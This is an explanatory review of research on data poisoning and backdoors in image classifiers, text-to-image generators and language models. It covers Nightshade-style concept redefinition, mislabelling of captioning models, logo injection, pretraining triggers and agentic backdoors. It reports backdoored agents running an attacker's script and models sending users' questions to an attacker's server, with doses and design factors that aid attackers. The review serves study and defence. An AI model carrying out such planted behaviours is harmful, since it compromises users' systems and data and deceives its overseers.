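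Low variation helps for the same reason as a unique cue in the counting model, because responding to the pattern causes little error on the clean data. The best trigger is therefore usually a feature that the model does not already rely on. For example, a faint pixel pattern that normally never changes is useless to a classifier until someone plants it, whereas grass is already useful, partly because it varies greatly between photographs.

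In these theories the trigger is easy to learn because it is new, which is a problem for the idea that attackers benefit from a model's existing shortcuts. However, the main results assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so they don't directly compare a new pattern with a natural shortcut such as grass.

Seddik and Seddik do cover one related case. If the trigger points towards the attacker's chosen class, a classifier trained only on clean data already responds to it, and with a strong enough trigger the attacker can exploit this natural shortcut without any poison. A tennis ball added to a photograph is an example of such a trigger.

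### Why some groups are easier to poison than others

Studies of subpopulation attacks, which make a model misclassify a chosen group of inputs without a trigger, show that the difficulty of redefining a group depends on more than its size. The number of competing examples is therefore not the only factor. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups are much easier to poison than others, especially in datasets whose classes are well separated. In datasets with poorly separated classes, difficulty depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the group.

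The same study found that the success of an attack correlates with a loss gap, the difference in loss between the clean model and a model that misclassifies the group. A small extension of the counting model shows why this might be. Let G be the total extra loss on clean data if the model starts to misclassify the group, and let g be the loss that this change saves on each poisoned example. Training favours the change when

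m > G / g

Suppose the group contains 100 clean examples, and each loses as much from the change as a poisoned example gains. If nothing else is affected, G = 100g and the attacker needs just over 100 poisoned examples, as in the original model. But if the model can't misclassify this group without also misclassifying 300 similar inputs with the same correct label, G = 400g and the attacker needs just over 400. An attacker can therefore need four times as much poison for one group as for another of the same size, because the model can't separate it as easily from similar inputs.

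This matters for redefinition, which should spread to related inputs. If a model can separate cows on beaches from other cows, a little poison can change its answer for the beach pictures, but the change will probably stay there. If the model treats all cows alike, the same change makes many more of its correct answers wrong, so the attack needs more poison but affects the whole concept.

Simplicity bias could therefore make some redefinitions require more poison. A network that relies on a few simple features will treat many clean pictures as similar, and each of those pictures competes with the poison. No study has tested this directly. A test would involve poisoning the same group in several models that differ only in how strongly they prefer simple features, then measuring how much poison each model needs and how far the change spreads.

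Even when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, a developer may not be able to tell which are poisoned from the pictures and labels alone, as with the cats in hats. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop a subpopulation attack. If 60 pictures of an unusual breed of cow are labelled "horse" and 40 are labelled "cow", only other, sufficiently similar cows could show which label is right.

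## Text-to-image models: making one word produce another thing

Attacks on image generators are the fullest demonstration so far that a small amount of poison can redefine an existing concept. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed such an attack, partly to discourage companies from training on artists' work without permission. After a successful attack, a request for a dog produces a picture of a cat, even though the request contains no trigger. The generators they attacked are now old, but they tested several signs that a concept had changed.

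A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. In the usual design, described in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and a feature extractor does the same for the picture. The generator learns to use the caption's numbers to remove random noise from the picture's numbers. To draw something new, it starts from noise and removes it in steps. Cross-attention is the part of the generator that links words to regions of the picture. Developers normally keep the text encoder and feature extractor fixed during this training, so poisoned data changes only how the generator connects the caption's numbers to the picture's.

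### How few pictures each word has

Generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but an attacker who wants to change one concept has to compete mainly with the pictures of that concept. Shan and colleagues pointed out that each concept appears in only a small part of the data, which they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned web pictures, over 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000 pictures.

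Their simplest attack paired ordinary pictures of one thing with captions about another. They tried it on 121 concepts (91 common objects and 30 art styles). One model was trained from scratch on about a million pictures, including an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. When 500 mislabelled pictures were added, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to an automatic classifier and 82% according to people.

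They also attacked three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and its successor SDXL, by poisoning the data for a further round of training. These models had already learned from an average of about 986,000 related examples per concept. The new round used 100,000 samples according to the main text, or 50,000 according to an appendix. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time with 750 mislabelled pictures and more than 90% of the time with 1,000.

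### Making each poisoned example count

The optimised version of Nightshade needs only about 100 poisoned examples. It uses captions that are plainly about the concept under attack and pictures that are typical of its replacement. To disguise the poison, the attacker slightly changes each picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to a person, but the feature extractor gives it numbers close to those of a cat.

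Shan and colleagues reasoned that typical pictures are more effective because they all push the model's parameters in the same direction. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, so a lot of what the model learns from one picture is irrelevant to the next.

As an invented example, suppose each of 5,000 clean dog pictures pushes the parameters with a strength of 1, but only 0.02 of that push is in a direction that all the pictures share. Together they push with a strength of 100 in the shared direction, and the rest largely cancels out. A hundred poisoned pictures, one-fiftieth as many, would match that total if they all pushed the opposite way at full strength.

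The poison's strength probably doesn't come from the disguise. Ding and colleagues compared disguised pictures with openly mislabelled ones, planting 40 of one kind or the other for each of 100 concepts. The mislabelled pictures were typical computer-generated ones. The model drew the poisoned concepts correctly 64% of the time after training on the mislabelled pictures and 81% of the time after training on the disguised ones, so the disguise made the attack weaker, though harder to notice.

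The fixed feature extractor converts the altered dog image into features close to a cat's before the generator receives it, so the generator is in effect given a cat with the wrong caption. The alteration is therefore not a shortcut that the generator learns to recognise, unlike the faint patterns that spoil image datasets.

### Whether the concept itself changed

Nightshade clearly changes how a model responds to ordinary prompts. The evidence that it also changes the model internally comes from cross-attention maps, which show which parts of a generated picture the model associates with a given word. Shan and colleagues found that, in a poisoned model, these maps highlighted the replacement instead of the original concept.

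Ding and colleagues repeated the test with a control. They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data in which 200 of 20,000 examples linked "bird" to chandeliers, and another on data that linked "fish" to bicycles. They asked both for a photo of a bird, starting from the same random noise. The map for "bird" showed a chandelier in the first model and a bird in the second, so the poison had changed the targeted concept in the first model, while poisoning "fish" had not changed "bird" in the second.

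However, the maps are weaker evidence than a probe of the model's internal activity would be. If a model draws a chandelier when asked for a bird, the picture contains no bird for the word to match. The maps confirm that the word now produces the wrong object, but the model may still contain everything it had learned about how birds look.

The change also spread to related concepts. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model produced the wrong pictures for requests such as a dragon or a castle in *The Lord of the Rings*. The effect was weaker for less related concepts and stronger with more poisoned data. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) independently found that poisoning one ordinary request affected others, and identified conceptual similarity as an important cause.

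This meets the condition that a redefinition should spread, but the fixed text encoder may explain much of the spread. The encoder gives "dog" and "puppy" similar numbers, so a generator that has learned to produce a cat for one will tend to do the same for the other. The generator does not need to reason about what follows from the new meaning of "dog", unlike the language models in the tests with implanted facts.

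Art styles were easier to change than objects. This may be because a style consists largely of colours and textures, which are highly available features, while an object also has a shape and parts that have to fit together. But Shan and colleagues didn't match styles and objects on other properties, so the difference could have another cause.

Later training on clean data undid only a little of the change. After 200,000 more clean samples, the attack on SDXL still succeeded 84% of the time. Concept sparsity limits how much clean training helps, because few of those samples would have shown the poisoned concept.

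### When many concepts are poisoned at once

An attack can also damage the whole generator, and this is easy to mistake for redefinition when only the poisoned concepts are tested. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 examples, including 40 poisoned ones for each concept attacked. The table shows how often the model's pictures matched the prompt.

| Poison | Concepts poisoned | Accuracy on poisoned concepts (%) | Accuracy on other concepts (%) |
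|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 90.0 |
| Openly mislabelled | 100 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| Openly mislabelled | 500 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| Disguised | 100 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Disguised | 500 | 58.4 | 54.8 |

Accuracy on the other concepts fell about as far as accuracy on the poisoned ones, and further in three of the four cases. Forty examples per concept were apparently too few to redefine "bird" in particular, but thousands of examples together made the model worse at drawing almost anything. Ding and colleagues call this "implosion". The cross-attention maps of an imploded model looked like random noise.

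Their explanation treats training as matching two networks of points, one for captions and one for pictures. They score the difficulty of the match mainly by how far each picture is from its own caption. Poisoning one concept barely changes this score, so they conjecture that the model learns the false link as easily as a true one. Poisoning hundreds of concepts links so many unrelated words and pictures that no practical model can fit them all, and the model produces meaningless averages. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) traces part of the interference to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention covers overlapping regions of the picture.

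### Why so little poison was enough

Shan and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the amount of related clean data, as the counting model predicts. But the attack needed poison equal to only about 2% of that data, while the counting model predicts more than 100%, at least 50 times as much.

The counting model predicts that a generator's share of wrong pictures will equal the poisoned share of the concept's training examples. The table applies this prediction to the simple mislabelling attack. The figure of 160 clean examples is an estimate that assumes related pictures were as common in the 100,000 new samples as in LAION-Aesthetic, where they would make up about 0.16% of the total (986,000 of 600 million).

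| Model and clean examples counted | Poisoned examples | Related clean examples | Predicted success (%) | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 2,260 | 18 | 77–82 |
| Pretrained, counting all earlier training | 750 | 986,000 | 0.1 | about 85 |
| Pretrained, counting only the new samples | 750 | about 160 | 82 | about 85 |
| Pretrained, counting only the new samples | 1,000 | about 160 | 86 | over 90 |

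The results for the pretrained models are much less puzzling if the poison competes only with the new samples. A relatively small dataset used to update a model is a much easier target for an attacker than the original training set.

This can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't apply to the model trained from scratch, where the attack did far better than predicted. It also doesn't explain why the optimised attack needs only about 100 examples. Against 160 clean examples, the predicted success rate would be 38%. And if the newest data replaced what came before, 200,000 further clean samples, with perhaps 330 related pictures among them, should have restored the concept.

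Shan and colleagues tested sparsity more directly than the other explanations. They compared concepts of different frequencies and found that rarer ones were easier to poison. The pattern was stronger when they counted pictures of related concepts as well as exact matches. Together with the linear relation, this is good evidence that competing clean data protects a concept. But sparsity explains only why an attacker has few clean examples to overcome, not why the attack needs just 2% as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

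The fall from 750–1,000 examples to about 100 suggests that consistency may help, but the optimised attack changed the captions, the pictures and the disguise together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence from a test of Nightshade on pictures of dogs. When all the poison targeted one fixed picture of a cat, the model reproduced that cat. When the poison targeted a variety of cats, either the clean data outweighed it and the model continued to draw dogs, or the quality of the model's pictures fell sharply.

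Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominating vs. Dominated*, found a related effect that occurs without poisoning. When a request names several things, one often crowds out the others, and limited variety in the training pictures makes this worse. A word whose training pictures all look alike seems to gain more influence over the generated picture.

Jang and colleagues' result also raises doubts about whether the model has learned a new meaning for "dog". They report that the model drew the same picture of a cat even when they asked for a dog playing in a pool, so it had attached a memorised picture to the word. A model that had learned to use "dog" for cats would have drawn a cat in the pool. They give examples rather than success rates, and their setup with a single target picture may not represent every version of the attack.

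Consistency also has a theoretical limit as an explanation. In the invented example, about 2% of the pictures captioned "dog" were poisoned, so a model trained until it fitted the data as well as possible would still draw a dog about 98% of the time. Consistent examples may have more influence early in training because the model learns them quickly, but that advantage lasts only if training stops before the model reaches the best fit, or if the model can't represent both meanings well.

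The explanation closest to the shortcut hypothesis is that generators rely on a few visual features for each concept, so an attacker has little to replace. Shan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the ease of changing styles supports it only weakly. A fair test would compare two equally consistent replacements, one recognisable by its colour and the other only by the arrangement of its parts, using the same amounts of poisoned and clean data for each. Nightshade shows that a small amount of poison can redefine a concept, but not that shortcuts are the reason.

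### Captions written by software

The simple version of the attack has become harder because developers no longer rely on captions from the web. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators. Since DALL-E 3 in 2023, all the surveyed developers who described their captioning have used a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to write the captions. If someone posts a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", this model replaces the caption with a correct one.

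Nightshade's disguised pictures avoid the problem, since a vision-language model still describes an altered picture of a dog as a dog. But an attacker has to design the disguise for a particular feature extractor, and Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect it to have little effect on generators that use a different one. Shan and colleagues, however, reported that Nightshade's poison transferred between the generators of 2023, so it is uncertain how well it would work on an unfamiliar modern generator.

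Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues instead altered pictures so that the captioning software itself would describe them wrongly. Three open captioning models gave the intended wrong description for between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures. A modified version of the attack succeeded against Microsoft's commercial service 42% of the time and Google's 45%, without access to the internals of either.

They then fine-tuned generators on 12,500 captioned pictures, with up to 125 wrongly captioned ones for each of 25 concepts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate rose quickly with the first few poisoned pictures.

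| Poisoned pictures per concept | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 25 | 58 |
| 50 | 82 |
| 75 | 87 |
| 100 | 89 |
| 125 | 95 |

With 125 pictures per concept, the attack also succeeded 94% of the time on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a generator from August 2024 with a newer, transformer-based design. Openly mislabelled pictures, which would work only if the developer kept the false captions, succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX. The newer design therefore gave no protection. FLUX has since had successors, so these results cover a recent generation of models but not the current one.

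These rates probably exaggerate how easily someone could redefine a single concept. The 125 pictures for each concept are only 1% of the fine-tuning data, but the pictures for all 25 concepts make up 25% of it. The measure also counts any picture that a classifier doesn't recognise as the requested concept, which is why a clean model scores 9%. Ding and colleagues saw damage to unrelated concepts when 8% of the data was poisoned, so general damage could have contributed to the results. However, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues note that the pictures often showed the intended replacement.

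The researchers also trained one model from scratch, on about 500,000 pictures with 500 wrongly captioned ones per concept. The poison was 2.5% of the data, well below its share in the fine-tuning experiments, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. This is further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on updating a finished model.

A filter that checks whether each picture matches its caption removed all the poison, along with 5% of the clean data. After the researchers redesigned the poison to evade the filter, it caught only 6% of the poison. Redrawing every picture with a generative model before captioning reduced captioning errors to 1.7%, but it also made the captions so much worse that a developer applying a common quality threshold would have had to discard more than a quarter of the dataset.

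### A logo that appears without being asked for

Someone can also alter what a generator draws without changing what any word means. Jang and colleagues blended small logos into objects, such as bags, in training pictures and left the captions unchanged. Models trained on these pictures drew the logo for prompts that didn't mention it.

This attack has no trigger. A prompt for a backpack still produces a backpack, but with a logo on it, whereas redefinition would make a prompt for a dog produce a cat. The model has learned a false regularity about pictures in general, much as a classifier learns that cows appear with grass.

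Jang and colleagues' logo attack needed far more poisoned data than Nightshade. They fine-tuned SDXL on 3,000 pictures from a set generated with Midjourney. The logo appeared in 10.5% of the model's output when a quarter of the training pictures contained it, 25.6% when half did, and 45.0% when all did. FLUX was less susceptible, producing the logo in 23.9% of its output when every training picture was poisoned, although Jang and colleagues caution against comparing models that differ in design and resolution.

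The logo appeared roughly half as often in the output as in the training data, which fits the counting model better than Nightshade's results do. When the logo isn't tied to a particular word, every clean picture trains the model to leave it out. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data produced it 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than when they poisoned every picture without tying the logo to a word.

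The logo was highly consistent, so repeating the same pattern doesn't always give poison more influence than its share of the data. However, logos are small and the rest of each picture remained varied and unpoisoned, while a typical Nightshade example replaces the whole subject.

Checking pictures individually did little to detect the logos. People rarely noticed them, and the language model GPT-4o rejected poisoned pictures only about as often as it wrongly rejected clean ones. GPT-4o did much better when Jang and colleagues gave it several pictures at once, because the repetition was then visible. A repeated pattern is easy for a generator to learn, but developers can also search for it.

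### Detecting and removing the disguise

The alterations that Nightshade makes to pictures are also regular enough to detect. *GLEAN* (2024) describes several existing methods for removing similar alterations. Some reconstruct the picture with a generative model, while another adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a model that fills in the detail.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a tool specifically to detect and remove the alterations that such protective software makes. They trained a network on publicly available examples to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct only what the software had added. The tool uses this reconstruction to decide whether the software has altered the picture, then subtracts the reconstruction from it. According to the University of Cambridge, the tool detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed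 the poison.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the alterations being simpler and more regular than the pictures they are added to. Less regular alterations might be harder to find. LightShed was trained on examples of known methods, so it might also miss a new one until someone collected examples and retrained it.

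Removing the disguise would not stop every version of the attack, because LightShed detects added patterns and an openly mislabelled picture of a cat has none. The developer has to notice that the caption is wrong. Captioning software does this well unless an attacker has altered the picture to fool it.

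## Language models: planting a trigger during pretraining

In language models, researchers have mostly studied backdoors with triggers that hardly ever appear in clean text. The poisoned examples therefore face almost no competition, whereas those that teach an image generator to draw cats for the word "dog" have to compete with correctly labeled pictures of dogs. The attacker plants the language model's backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open web.

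### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and datasets grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

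The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so random text has a very high perplexity. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training at every model size, and text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

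Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate them. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the behaviour appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data. A fourfold change in clean data therefore made little difference by itself.

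The researchers didn't vary the amount of data for the two largest models, so the effects of model size and data amount could still partly cancel out there. These two models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, somewhat earlier than the smallest model. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest effect. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore nearly constant, but it may fall slightly as models grow.

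*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also found, in a small experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, that the attack succeeded every time with 250 poisoned documents and that raising the number to 5,000 added nothing. But 50 documents already worked 56% to 79% of the time, so the exact threshold depends on the set-up.

### Share, spacing and order

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share. (Damage to a model's general quality is a separate question, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses in terms of the share.)

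The spacing of the poison had some effect. A model trains on batches, which are groups of examples it processes before each update to its parameters. When the researchers packed poisoned examples densely into batches, they needed more of them to plant the trigger. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and dense packing puts the same amount of poison into fewer steps.

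A study of models that summarise computer code fits this explanation. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that one attack worked more than 30% of the time when the model trained on one example at a time and never worked with larger batches. Poisoned web pages would normally be scattered through a large dataset, which favours the attacker.

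Souly and colleagues also poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through its pretraining, halfway through and near the end. The model learned the backdoor equally quickly each time. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success over the same range of dataset sizes. According to the formula they fitted to those results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

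The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of data. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the number of examples needed for the attack from 20 to 90. In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the poison was shuffled among the clean examples. If all the poison came first, enough clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

The design of the Llama experiment limits what it shows about competing clean data. The clean examples that most nearly contradicted the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and the poisoned examples. They increased the number of harmless requests a hundredfold, but those requests have little to do with the backdoor.

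### Why a rare cue needs a fixed number

In the counting model, web pages without the trigger don't compete with the poison, however many a developer adds, which explains why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. But the counting model leaves out any forgetting between poisoned documents. If 250 of them are spread evenly through the training data, one appears about every 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about every billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. If forgetting were strong, an attacker would have to plant more documents for the larger model. Souly and colleagues saw no sign of this, so unrelated text probably erases little of the association, at least while poisoned documents keep appearing in training.

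The most direct evidence of what happens when the cue does appear in clean data comes from models trained on DNA, which predict the next part of a genetic sequence much as language models predict the next word. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted three short sequences as triggers in two such models. In the model that reads DNA in six-letter tokens, two triggers worked nearly every time once about 1% of the data was poisoned, but the third never worked, even at 2%.

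The failed trigger ended in the third most common token in the dataset, which occurred about 31 million times naturally and about 27,000 times in the poison. The final tokens of the other two triggers occurred on the order of a million times each. The second model, which reads DNA one letter at a time, learned all three triggers.

The researchers had removed the complete third trigger from the clean data, so the full phrase appeared only in poisoned examples. Their tests suggest that the model based its prediction mainly on the last token, so the poisoned examples competed with all 31 million natural occurrences of that token. How rare a cue is therefore depends on the units in which the model processes it, which may differ from the phrase a person would see.

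This explanation is based on a single failed trigger, and the frequency of the last token can't fully account for the failure. Clean occurrences of the last token also outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 200 to one for the triggers that worked, so the model must have used the earlier tokens too to tell the poison apart from ordinary DNA.

Wang and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 to plant a backdoor in the code models. Rare cues had a similar advantage here, since triggers made of rarer tokens worked more often and went off by accident less often.

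### A backdoor in a working agent

The 250-document result involved a simple behaviour, writing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as a policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, whether the pattern holds for larger models, and whether backdoors survive realistic training after pretraining.

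Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a trigger planted during pretraining could make a model take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, almost all of it ordinary web text. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. This post-training had three stages: imitating good answers, learning to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and earns a reward for completing them. The attack succeeded if the agent wrote a command that would download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

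The researchers compared an ordinary cue with a rare one. The ordinary cue was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without an attacker putting it there. The rare cue was a run of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. For both cues, some poisoned documents stated in prose that the cue calls for the command, while others showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the cue with the command.

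The table gives the results for documents that stated the rule, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Cue | Parameters | Success at least once in 32 attempts (%) | Success on a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
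| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first measure because a deployed agent may encounter the cue many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is closer to the attack success rates in most other studies.

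The rare string also triggered the attack on only a few requests. With the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would be roughly 40%.

The poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and after post-training the poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the cue was absent. The poison did not affect general ability, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

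Documents that stated the rule worked far better than conversations that demonstrated it. In the largest model, the attack using conversations succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on only 3.2% of requests with the ordinary string and on almost none with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach the model a way of responding, which post-training can overwrite, while a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact, which it can apply in a new format. Researchers who implant false beliefs through documents rely on a similar effect.

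The experiments didn't test whether the models held anything like a belief. The two sets of documents also differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, and the conversations used formats that never matched the agent's own.

### Comparing the doses

A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so this is roughly 500,000 documents. They contain more than 200 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

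Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, including 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens. The 250-document attack used about as much text, but in a tenth as many documents. The success rates in the table count any success in 32 attempts, after all post-training.

| Behaviour, cue and model size | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison share (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, rare cue, 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016 | Reliable gibberish |
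| Harmful command, rare cue, 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005 | 1.4% |
| Harmful command, rare cue, 4 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| Harmful command, rare cue, 4 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1 | 20.0% |
| Harmful command, ordinary cue, 4 billion | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005 | 0% |
| Harmful command, ordinary cue, 4 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1 | 92.7% |

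The figures for the rare cue come from one run at each dose, and the 20.0% is the highest of the three runs that average 10.5%. The 1.4% is a real effect, because the same requests without the cue never produced the command, but it amounts to about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. None of the five agents trained with 250 poisoned documents, across the three model sizes, ever produced the command.

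These results don't contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, because the two studies planted very different behaviours. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, so the model only has to stop writing sensibly. For the harmful command, the model must memorise one exact address and reproduce it in a suitable command. Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish directly after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' models first had to learn a new format and go through three stages of clean training.

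The number of poisoned documents needed for one behaviour is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it may not be 250 for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens in all their main runs, so those runs can't show whether the number needed for a harmful command grows with the dataset.

A few of their side experiments come closer, because they planted 50,000 rare-cue documents in datasets of different sizes. The rate of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. These figures show no clear trend, and each comes from one run. In the main experiment, repeated runs with identical settings varied from 0.3% to 9.4%, so the differences could be mostly chance. It is therefore unknown whether a near-constant number of planted documents is enough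 to make agents take harmful actions, regardless of dataset size.

These counts refer to documents that reach the training set. An attacker may have to publish many more, since developers discard much of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much text planted in public discussions would end up in the training set.

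### Larger models

Hu and colleagues' results show the effect of model size more clearly than Souly and colleagues' do. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same amount of text with the same dose of poison, so the extra clean data that larger models normally receive can't have hidden an effect of size. With documents that stated the rule, average success rose with model size for both cues. On a single attempt with the ordinary string, it rose from 0.7% to 50.9%.

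Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. A simpler possibility is that larger models are better at memorising an exact address from the same number of examples. The paper's measurements after pretraining can't distinguish these explanations, because the models had not yet learned the test's format and often failed for that reason.

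The memorisation account would also help explain why model size mattered so little for gibberish, since producing it requires no exact recall. If that account is right, larger models may help attackers most with complicated behaviours, which small models learn badly. But the largest agent had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at larger sizes.

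### What clean post-training does to a backdoor

Hu and colleagues' post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor from the largest model. With the ordinary string, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Training on a hundred such examples reduced the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

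Clean training can make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models to send users' questions to an attacker's server that returned good answers. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions. The server's good answers earned rewards, so the models learned to use it more.

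In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the behaviour was undetectable for the first 144 training steps but appeared in nearly all answers to the training questions by step 300. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, the rate reached about 98%. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. When Lai and colleagues planted the behaviour more weakly, reinforcement learning didn't amplify it, probably because the model produced it too rarely to be rewarded. They planted it during fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether a few pretraining documents could plant it strongly enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

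Later training may mainly affect the behaviours that come up during it, which could explain all three results. Souly and colleagues trained directly against answering in German. Lai and colleagues' training rewarded the use of the server. In Hu and colleagues' post-training, the harmful command presumably came up too rarely to be rewarded or corrected. If this explanation is right, the survival of a backdoor would depend heavily on whether post-training elicits the planted behaviour, but this is a conjecture because the three studies differ in many other ways.

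### Is a familiar cue easier to exploit?

In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the ordinary string worked 50.9% of the time on a single attempt and the rare one 1.8%. Several differences in the comparison could explain this gap. One, which would support the shortcut hypothesis, is that a file path with a company's name in it is a meaningful, familiar feature, so the model may use it more easily than a run of odd characters.

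The biggest difference is how the cue reached the agent. The ordinary string appeared in the user's own request for help with a realistic set-up task, where downloading and running a script can be natural. The rare string appeared in a chat message, log or similar text attached to an unrelated task, such as checking a file, and the researchers had excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The agent therefore had to do something the user hadn't asked for when it saw the rare string, but might only have had to pick the wrong script when it saw the ordinary one.

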